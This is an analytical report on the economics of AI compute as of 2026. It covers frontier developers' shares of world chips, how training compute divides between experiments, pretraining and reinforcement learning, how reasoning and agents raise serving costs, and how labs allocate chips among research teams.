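The five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published estimates for each of them in September 2026. The worldwide operating total was about 16 million H100-equivalents if buyers took one quarter to install their chips, or about 12 million if they took two.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
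|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 6.13 | 38% | 51% |

The 51% in the last column is slightly too high. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about one quarter in its central estimates for DeepMind and Meta, so a two-quarter delay would lower their chip counts as well as the world total. With that correction, the five developers had about 5.6 million H100-equivalents, or 47% of 12 million. "Less than half" is therefore the best reading, though the share is not far below half if installation was slow. Including Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models would add a few percentage points.

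These figures count the chips available to each developer, including any that were idle. The 16 million is also an estimate of installed chips, so some of the compute outside the five developers may have been idle.

By Epoch AI's central estimates, about 1.6 million of the roughly 10 million H100-equivalents that the five developers didn't use were Google's and Meta's own chips for advertising, recommendations and other internal work. Up to another 440,000 ran OpenAI's models for Microsoft, which leaves about 8 million.

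Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the remainder, but it names some likely users. Smaller developers of language models need chips for training and serving, and many companies run open-weight models. Other chips run models for images, sound, biology and robotics. The remainder also includes chips in China, whose buyers Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists among the main owners. Much of the compute outside the five developers may therefore still go to language models.

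Epoch AI's September estimates stop at December 2025, and it gives 2026 figures for only some of the companies. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in its Colossus data centres. Anthropic rents the first site, which leaves up to 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, compared with 0.6 million at the end of 2025. If the world's operating compute kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, it reached about 28 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, and SpaceXAI's share stayed at about 4%.

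Anthropic's share of the world's operating compute has probably risen. Its compute bill grew 3.4-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. After adjusting for the roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices that Epoch AI reported in May, Anthropic was renting about 2.6 times as much compute. The world's operating compute would have grown 2.3-fold over the same nine months at the 2025 growth rate. Anthropic's share would therefore have risen from 7% to about 8%, or slightly less if its growing use of short-term contracts pushed its prices up by more than 30%. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the rest of the industry.

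## How development compute divides among experiments, pretraining and post-training

Most development compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Within final runs, pretraining used to take about 99% of the compute, but post-training has grown so fast that xAI described its reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the scale of pretraining.

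### How much goes to final runs

Denain and Wu divided the estimated cost of each company's final runs by its development compute. Developers pay for a model's training months before they release it, so the estimates pair each period of spending with models that came out about a quarter later.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
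| Release dates of the models | April 2024–March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 |
| Development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu mostly converted the number of operations used to train each model into dollars. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different inputs, assuming an 80% chance that pretraining utilisation was between 15% and 35% and that a chip-hour cost between $1.50 and $3. Within those ranges, a run costs 4.7 times as much at the lowest utilisation and highest price as at the highest utilisation and lowest price. Each repetition used the same utilisation and price for every model, so an error in either input doesn't average out across models.

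The development totals are uncertain. Denain and Wu's $141 million for MiniMax supposedly covers 12 months, but Epoch AI gives $142 million for just the last nine of those months. If the 12-month total was $170 million, MiniMax's share would be 19%. Z.ai's total includes only what it paid outside suppliers, so it omits any development work on hardware that Z.ai owned. Z.ai's figures also depend on the period chosen, because it spent about $183 million of its $216 million in the second half. If the period started and ended one quarter later, and spending stayed at its early 2025 rate, the total would rise to about $290 million and the share would fall to 9%.

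The share of MiniMax's development compute used for final runs also depends on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the total. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used 32.7% of development compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%.

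### What GPT-4.5 cost to train

OpenAI's 9.6% depends mainly on the estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the size of the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip. The run used Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, which Epoch AI examined in satellite images, and probably lasted from May to September 2024. Epoch AI gives each input a 10% chance of being below its low value and a 10% chance of being above its high value. The middle column uses the geometric mean of these two values.

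| GPT-4.5 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours (million) | 86 | 185 | 396 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost ($ million) | 130 | 390 | 1,190 |

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If they are independent and follow log-normal distributions, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between about $205 million and $750 million. Epoch AI's later articles don't narrow this range. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million for pretraining as an illustration, but a note in it gives an expected cost slightly below Grok 4's $500 million.

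The other models were much cheaper to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At the middle of that range, with 30% utilisation and $2 a chip-hour, the run would have cost about $42 million. GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly 80% of the $480 million total for final runs. Replacing the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 with $205 million or $750 million would put final runs at 6% or 17% of OpenAI's development compute. That share depends less on the assumption about how OpenAI wrote off its research costs, which gives the $5 billion total for development compute.

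Final training runs probably took a smaller share of OpenAI's development compute in 2025. Spending on development compute rose to about $8.3 billion, while GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If final runs cost $480 million again, they made up about 6% of that spending.

### What fills the rest

No frontier developer has published how it divides the other 80% or 90% among experiments, synthetic data, testing and unreleased models. Smaller, more open projects give some idea of where the costs come from.

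*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI spent about nine days post-training the 32-billion-parameter version of its open model of the same name. The institute ran each stage several times with different settings, because there is less theory to guide post-training than pretraining. Testing intermediate versions also took a larger share of compute than during pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

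Failed runs can also use a substantial share of compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a small project that adapted existing models to Cantonese. Its main reinforcement learning stage took 2,472 GPU-hours, of which 775 (31%) went to failed attempts. A frontier developer may waste a smaller proportion on its largest runs, since each failure there would waste far more compute.

Some of the rest is training that contributes to a released model only indirectly. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics and programming, and used their output to train the final model. Whether the specialists' training counts as part of the final run depends on the definition. A narrow definition that includes only the training of the model customers use would classify a large amount of reinforcement learning as data generation.

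If experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, they also account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. In the table, utilisation is assumed to be two or three times as high in final runs as in everything else.

| Final runs' share | Of spending | Of operations, at 2× utilisation | Of operations, at 3× utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 24% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 30% |
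| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 47% |

Final runs would account for half of OpenAI's development operations only if their utilisation were more than nine times that of the other work, which is implausible. At MiniMax a factor of 3.4 would be enough, so final runs could conceivably have taken half of its operations. Reinforcement learning makes such a high share less likely, because its utilisation is low even in a final run.

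### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company at the frontier has to test many plausible research directions at scale. A company behind it can learn from papers, rumours and rivals' models which directions worked, so it should be able to put more of its development compute into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this argument. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that these exchanges may have contained 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to a smaller one.

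Z.ai is an exception, because its share was close to OpenAI's even though it was also well behind the frontier. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which is weak evidence that Z.ai also learned from a rival, but GLM-5 could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

Data from three companies can't settle the matter, especially since their ranges overlap and MiniMax's lead over Z.ai depends heavily on one video model. The OpenAI figure also covers an earlier period and would have been far lower if GPT-4.5 had been released a few months later.

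A more basic problem with using these shares as a test is that they measure how much a company chose to spend on experiments, which may be more than it needed to keep up. A follower that saves money by copying one method may spend it on testing another. MiniMax spent about $109 million on development outside its final runs, about a fortieth of OpenAI's $4.5 billion, and still released competitive models. That is consistent with large savings from copying, even though most of MiniMax's development compute went to work outside the final runs.

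*Keeping up with the GPTs* points out, however, that a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own. Training on a rival's output can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but the follower probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself, including the experiments that requires.

### Why reinforcement learning is mostly inference

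Several research groups have measured how much reinforcement learning time goes to generating attempts, which is inference, rather than to scoring them and updating the model.

Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of training a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating attempts took 49% of the time with requests modelled on ordinary customer traffic and 58% with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take up to 70% of computing resources when attempts can be as long as 16,000 tokens. At the same limit, *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, rising above 95% when attempts could reach 32,000 tokens or more. The shares differ because of the software as well as the length of the attempts, but generation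 accounted for about half or more in every case.

Generation is slow, as serving is, because the chips spend much of their time reading parameters from memory. In the simplest reinforcement learning set-up, the update also can't start until the longest attempt is finished. In an example from *BatchGen* (2026), 16 GPUs generate 256 attempts at once. The last eight or fewer attempts, each over 40,000 tokens long, take 30% to 80% of the generation time, leaving most of the GPUs' capacity unused. In *History Rhymes*, the GPU that finished first was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

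These delays make reinforcement learning look larger when measured in dollars than in operations. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If the model learns from every token it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. Where generation takes 80% of the time, its utilisation must therefore be about a twelfth of that during training. Denain and Wu's two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning have midpoints of roughly 10% and 3%, and using the second instead of the first would triple the estimated cost.

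Grading can add inference. Checking a mathematical answer takes almost no compute, but developers often use a model to grade tasks without a clear right answer. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also learns to grade attempts, writing out its reasoning as it grades.

### Post-training compared with pretraining

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which was 0.2% of the pretraining total. The post-training figure excludes the compute used to train the R1 models, whose reasoning DeepSeek transferred to V3. Most language models until late 2024 used a larger share for post-training, about 1% of pretraining compute according to Epoch AI.

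A year later, DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the model's pretraining cost. DeepSeek built V3.2 by further pretraining a model from the V3 line on about 946 billion tokens, so "pretraining cost" is slightly ambiguous. If it means the cost of the original V3 run, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, over 50 times as much as for V3. If it covers only the further pretraining, 10% would be about 17,000 GPU-hours at V3's rate. The first reading is more likely, because DeepSeek presents the budget as a major expansion and trained specialist models in six fields.

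xAI says in *Grok 4* (2025) that it ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that this was ten times the compute xAI had used for reinforcement learning on Grok 3. xAI didn't give the amounts or say whether it was comparing chip-hours or operations. The phrase most naturally means that pretraining and post-training each took about half of the final run, but if xAI was comparing chip-hours, reinforcement learning probably used far fewer operations than pretraining.

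Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the coding model's compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This is the highest published share, though it includes further pretraining as well as post-training. The other 15% is presumably the compute Moonshot used to train the base model. Cursor didn't have to supply that compute, so a developer starting from nothing might choose a different ratio. Cursor and SpaceXAI are now training a larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

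When a developer builds several models on the same base model, post-training's share of one model's cost differs from its share of the developer's spending for the year. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base. Suppose a developer spends $100 million in a year pretraining a base and $30 million post-training each of three models built on it. Post-training is 23% of the cost of each model considered alone, but 47% of the year's total.

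Post-training compute could grow quickly because it started as a small fraction of pretraining compute. When post-training is 1% of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the cost of the final run by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this will soon make such increases impractical.

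Pretraining compute has also kept growing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, its pretraining took about three times as many operations, so DeepSeek would have had to roughly triple post-training compute to keep its ratio to pretraining constant.

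Research on the best ratio of pretraining to reinforcement learning is still early. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested small models and found that extra pretraining helps more at low compute budgets, while reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and finds instead that pretraining should always get the most compute, and that reinforcement learning's best share rises at first and then falls. Neither result comes from a training run near frontier scale, so developers' own choices are better evidence for now, though competition and deadlines also influence them.

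The ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute largely determines how much of a final run is inference. If reinforcement learning takes as many chip-hours as pretraining and 80% of them go to generation, inference is 40% of the run. If reinforcement learning takes a tenth as many, with the same share going to generation, inference is about 7%.

### Developers' own use of their models

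Employees' own use of AI models adds inference outside training, and it has grown quickly. The Next Web reports that nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees used its coding agent, Codex, by mid-2026, up from about 40% in August 2025. Mink reports in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that by September, agents in OpenAI's research operation ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. However, running time is a poor guide to compute because an agent may spend hours waiting for a test to finish.

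OpenAI's figures for the daily value of this inference in August 2026 are more useful. The reported percentiles suggest that a tenth of the research staff used at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% used at least $600, which would put the average at $940 or more. That comes to about $340 million a year for every 1,000 people, or about 1% of the $32 billion OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026. The average could be much higher, since a few people may use far more than $7,000, but valuing the use at API prices probably overstates its cost.

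At that level, staff use was small, but it was doubling roughly every month. Three more doublings would take it to almost 9% of the training plan for every 1,000 people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading developer will use 5% to 10% of its compute to run the AIs that automate its research, and much more for the experiments themselves. OpenAI may reach that range soon if the growth continues, though chip shortages could slow it.

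Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In an experiment that Anthropic described in April 2026, nine agents spent a combined 800 hours on a safety research problem and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. They closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. At that price, developers have reason to run many more agents, and the experiments those agents start also need chips.

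Staff use of AI models doesn't always count towards the developer's own compute. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says that an internal Meta leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" showed employees using 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $900 million a year. If most of the tokens came from Claude, as the leaderboard's name suggests, most of the compute used to produce them counts as Anthropic's serving compute, even when Meta's researchers used the tokens to build a competing model.

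## How tokens served, reasoning and agents raise the cost of serving

The cost of training a model is fixed once training ends, but the cost of serving it grows with every token customers use. By a common rule of thumb, processing 60 trillion tokens for customers takes as much computation as training the same model on 20 trillion. Google's APIs now process 60 trillion tokens in about 31 hours, though across many models. The cost of any given result is falling quickly, but serving bills keep rising because people use models more and because reasoning models and agents need far more tokens per task than a simple chatbot does.

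### When serving overtakes training

The rule of thumb is the one used earlier for reinforcement learning: six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token served. Training takes more because the chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to change each parameter. Let N be the number of parameters the model uses for each token, D the number of training tokens, and S the number of tokens served. Training and serving have taken the same number of operations when:

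6 × N × D = 2 × N × S, so S = 3 × D

N cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the model's size. S includes both input and output tokens, because both pass through the same parameters.

The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so it understates the compute needed to serve long documents. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which adds to training compute and makes the crossover come later. And it assumes that customers use the same model the developer trained. If they mostly use a smaller version with a tenth of the parameters, that version must process 600 trillion tokens before serving it has used as much compute as training the large one.

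Final runs are also only part of development. If they take 18% of development operations, one of the estimates for OpenAI, serving has to reach about 333 trillion tokens to use as many operations as all of development.

### Why the crossover in dollars is different

An operation usually costs more in serving than in training, because serving keeps the chips less busy. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which cost about $22 million on H100s at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour. At 10% utilisation, serving costs about $1.12 per million tokens, so the serving bill reaches $22 million after only 20 trillion tokens. The general formula is:

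tokens at equal cost = 3 × D × (serving utilisation ÷ training utilisation) × (training chip price ÷ serving chip price)

The table applies it to the same model, with training utilisation at 30%.

| Serving utilisation | Price of serving chips compared with training chips | Tokens at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Same | 60 trillion |
| 10% | Same | 20 trillion |
| 10% | Half | 40 trillion |
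| 10% | One and a half times | 13 trillion |
| 0.2% | Same | 0.4 trillion |

The 0.2% comes from the earlier example of chips that handle one request at a time. No developer would serve a popular model that way, but the row shows roughly how much depends on the serving software.

OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. This delays the dollar crossover. Chips designed for inference should also delay it. Google now makes separate chips for training and inference, and OpenAI has its own inference chip, Jalapeño. If the expensive capacity that OpenAI bought at short notice in 2025 went mainly to serving, it moved the crossover earlier.

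The cost of serving a model can exceed the cost of its final training run within weeks. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference for all its models in those four months, roughly ten times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. Even if GPT-5 accounted for only a quarter of that spending, serving it cost more than twice as much as GPT-4.5's final run, and GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5.

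### How many tokens developers serve

Google has published the longest series of token counts. Across all its products, it processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). The count grew roughly 50-fold in the first year and 7-fold in the second. Google (2025) also reported monthly totals of 980 trillion for July 2025 and more than 1,300 trillion for October 2025.

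The newest counts cover only APIs, which businesses and programmers use to connect their own software to a model. Google's counts come from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. OpenAI's come from OpenAI (2025) and a company statement of 31 March 2026 reported by The Stack.

| Billion tokens a minute | Google's APIs | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 | 6 (October) |
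| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 10 | Not given |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16 | Over 15 (end of March) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22 | Not given |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 32 | Not given |

Google's API token count grew about 4.6-fold in a year. Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google was still "supply constrained" in July, so the count would probably have grown faster with more chips.

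These counts are hard to compare because they include different things. In May 2026, Google's APIs were processing about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 820 trillion a month, which was a quarter of Google's total. Most of the rest presumably came from products such as Search, whose AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users. Divided among those users, the rest comes to about 950,000 tokens a month each, or some 24,000 words a day. People don't read that much in AI Overviews, so most of these tokens must be text that models process or generate in the background.

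OpenAI's figure covers its API and presumably leaves out ChatGPT. It therefore doesn't follow from the table that Google serves more tokens than OpenAI.

Google's total may also include use by its own staff. Its internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May, up from half a trillion in March. The May figure is about 3% of the total, and most of this internal use should count as development.

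Large customers can noticeably change the API counts. Meta's employees reportedly used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days, or 1.7 billion a minute, which is more than a tenth of OpenAI's total API traffic in March.

A token count is also a poor measure of compute. A token from a small model may take a hundredth of the operations of a token from a large one, and an output token usually costs more to process than an input token. If a developer moves its free users to a small model and they send twice as many requests, their token count doubles while the compute used to serve them may fall.

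### Why reasoning answers and agents cost more

A simple chatbot generates only a reply to the question. Before replying, a reasoning model also generates its reasoning, which can run to many thousands of tokens that the customer may never see. The chips generate these tokens one after another, just as they generate the reply.

An agent calls the model many times in the course of one task. It might open a file, edit it, run a test and read the error message, with a new call to the model after each step. Each call includes the instructions and everything that has happened so far, so the model has to take in a growing history again and again. If a task takes n calls, starts with c tokens of text and adds g tokens to the history with each call, the total input is:

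input tokens = n × c + g × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Suppose a programming agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, then makes 50 calls. In each call it writes 1,000 tokens and gets back 1,000 tokens of results. The last call has 118,000 input tokens, but the 50 calls together have 3.45 million.

Developers avoid much of the repeated work by caching, or storing, the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Customers then pay less for that part of the input.

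The task's cost in the table is based on the $2 per million tokens that Google charges for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026. Rijo doesn't specify whether that price is for input or output. The table's costs are calculated as if it were the input price, with output costing six times as much and cached input a tenth as much. These ratios and the token counts are assumptions, though similar ratios are common in developers' price lists.

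| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price without caching | Price with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 500 | $0.007 | $0.007 |
| Reasoning answer | 500 | 10,000 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| Agent, 50 calls | 3.45 million | 50,000 | $7.50 | $1.50 |
| Agent, 100 calls | 11.9 million | 100,000 | $25.00 | $3.97 |
| Four attempts by the 50-call agent | 13.8 million | 200,000 | $30.00 | $6.01 |

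The reasoning answer costs 17 times as much as the short one, entirely because of its longer output. The 50-call agent costs more than 200 times as much as the short answer with caching and about 1,000 times as much without it. Doubling the number of calls more than doubles the price in both columns.

The last row covers systems that attempt the same task several times and keep the best result. This can improve the answers, but the customer also pays for the rejected attempts.

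The developer's own cost is normally lower than these prices. At a 60% margin, the cached 50-call task would cost the developer about 60 cents.

A single video request can also be expensive. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that people made about 330 million videos with OpenAI's Sora 2 in 2025, at a total cost of around $250 million. That is nearly 80 cents for a ten-second clip, about as much as a hundred short text answers at the prices above.

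Customers are giving agents more of this expensive work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, though those agents may have been working on different tasks.

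Use within OpenAI has grown even faster. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. This internal use doesn't count as serving, and employees have unusually easy access to the models. But if customers start working the same way, serving could grow many times over without any new users.

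Some of that is already visible in ordinary chatbots. The Gemini app's monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million in the year to May 2026, while its daily requests grew more than sevenfold, so the average user was making about three times as many requests.

### Cheaper results and larger bills

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

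Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5 to 10 times a year. It also cites research that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which it also cites, was 10-fold to 1,000-fold for token prices at a fixed level of performance. The rate depends on the test and the score chosen. Small models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than on customers' real work, in which case benchmark figures overstate the savings.

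Total spending on serving is the cost of each result multiplied by the number of results. If the cost falls 13-fold and customers want 39 times as many results, spending triples. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026), writing for OpenAI, describes this as Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes so many new uses worthwhile that total consumption rises. Friar's examples include a company that reviews every contract because each review has become cheap.

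The Jevons paradox probably explains only part of the growth in use. It applies only when lower costs cause the extra use, but much of the recent growth came from agents doing work that no model could do a year or two earlier at any price.

Many customers also switch to a better model when one comes out and give it harder tasks, so the price of last year's performance matters less to them. Google's figures fit this explanation. Its API traffic grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the cost of a token had fallen 13-fold, serving that traffic would have cost about a third as much as the year before, and Google would have had chips to spare, but it was short of them. Its average cost per token must have fallen much less than 13-fold, unless other uses took up all the chips it saved.

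OpenAI's experience was similar in 2025, when its serving bill more than tripled. Even if the cost of each unit of work had fallen fivefold, the low end of the estimate in *The Price of Progress*, a tripled bill would mean that OpenAI did 15 times as much work. It seems more plausible that the cost per unit fell by less and that the work shifted to harder tasks.

### How developers hold costs down

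Batching, or processing many requests together, saves the most money. In the earlier example of a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 H100s, the chips could process about 540 requests at once before the arithmetic took as long as reading the parameters. Up to that point, each extra request adds very little to the cost.

Agents make large batches harder to achieve because they build up long histories. Caching the results for a long history saves a lot of arithmetic, but the stored results take up memory, which leaves room for fewer requests, and the chips have to read those results again for every new token.

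Larger batches also make each customer wait longer. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), OpenAI began offering a faster version of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that writes 300 tokens a second, up to eight times the normal speed, at six times the standard price. An agent would take under three minutes to write 50,000 tokens at that speed, and about 22 minutes at an eighth of it. Smaller batches are a likely reason for the higher price, though OpenAI may also use different chips or charge what customers will pay.

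Developers can save more by giving easy work to a smaller model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra in ability at a fifth of the price. A routing program can choose between such models for each request. If it sends 80% of requests to a model that costs a fifth as much, the average cost falls by 64%. But if a quarter of the requests sent to the small model fail and the large one has to repeat them, the average cost falls by only 44%.

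These savings depend on how customers use models. Pichai said that top companies process about a trillion tokens a day, and that moving 80% of that work from other frontier models to Gemini 3.5 Flash would save over $1 billion a year. That is a saving of at least $3.42 per million tokens moved. With caching, the 50-call agent in the table averages just 43 cents per million tokens, because nearly all of its tokens are cached input. A company whose agents work that way would save far less than Pichai's figure.

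A model that needs fewer tokens for the same task costs less to serve. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached a record score on a test of coding agents with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. In the 50-call example, cutting the output by 54% would also shorten the history, reducing the price with caching by a third, from $1.50 to $1.00. For simple decisions, OpenAI now has a service in which a model picks from preset options, so it writes very little.

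Improvements in chips and software lower the cost of every request. In the second quarter of 2026, Google cut the cost of responses in AI Mode, its conversational search product, to the lowest level since the product's launch, even as it added more advanced features. OpenAI measured higher peak throughput per kilowatt on the Jalapeño chip than on the commercial systems in the comparison. The test used an open model with 120 billion parameters, and the chip's advantage could differ on OpenAI's much larger private models.

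Usage limits matter most where customers pay nothing or a flat monthly fee, because heavy users then cost the developer more without paying more. On 9 October 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, removing access to the more capable Flash and Pro models without giving a reason. OpenAI halved usage allowances when it announced its new products in September, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). It also introduced a $500 plan with 25 times the usage of its Plus subscription.

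Price changes affect how much people use a model, but not how much compute each request takes. A developer that is short of chips can raise prices to reduce demand, or charge extra for speed and keep the standard price low. Cutting the price of an efficient model can save compute if it draws customers away from a larger one. If GPT-6.1 Sol takes a fifth of the compute of GPT-6 Astra, as its price suggests, customers who switch to it save OpenAI compute as long as their usage grows less than fivefold.

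## How laboratories share chips among research teams

Researchers at an AI developer compete with one another for its development compute. Reporting on OpenAI and Google suggests that senior executives decide how much compute research gets as a whole, give the main model what it needs, and leave the rest for smaller teams. A team that needs more chips before the next budget has to ask for them. Meta has revealed less about its procedure, and Anthropic has revealed almost nothing.

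Technology companies used to spend most of their research budgets on salaries, so managers steered research mainly by assigning people. Stripe co-founder John Collison made this point to Google's Sundar Pichai on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026. Pichai replied that Google had always had a compute budget, but chips had become so scarce that he set aside an hour a week to think about who gets them. He can look up how much computing each project and team is using.

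### How much research gets

Google decides most of how it will divide its chips years in advance. Its cloud division forecasts customer demand, and the company plans for its own needs at the same time. EconoTimes reports that the chips Google had in October 2026 reflected choices Pichai made in 2024.

Google DeepMind's first claim on compute matters most at the planning stage, because Pichai treats signed contracts with cloud customers as "sacrosanct". If DeepMind later needs more compute than planned, Google has to rent extra capacity or take chips from its own products and less urgent research. This may explain a complaint, which CNBC heard from a source and The Decoder summarised, that Google allocates capacity years ahead but can change its priorities with little notice.

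OpenAI's research and product groups were already fighting over chips in 2023, according to an email from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described in BestHub's *OpenAI's Internal Power Struggle*. The product group needed chips for ChatGPT and the API, while the researchers' demand was almost unlimited. In a 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it didn't have enough compute for even those. His list covers products more than research teams, but a team whose work serves neither goal probably struggles to get chips.

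According to Fortune (2026), Meta's most senior executives lead Meta Compute, a group that Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2026 to secure computing capacity. This means top executives make the decisions about Meta's total supply, but it doesn't show who divides the chips inside Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### The main model and everyone else

A large training run needs many chips at once for months, and the other teams must share the rest. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips for research and its main run uses 60. If the run grows by a third, to 80, the other teams lose half of their chips.

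In 2024, a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work, according to Andrew Dai, who was a researcher there at the time (Bloomberg, *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, 2026). Google keeps a pool of computing for individual researchers, but Dai says it is tight whenever the company is training a large model.

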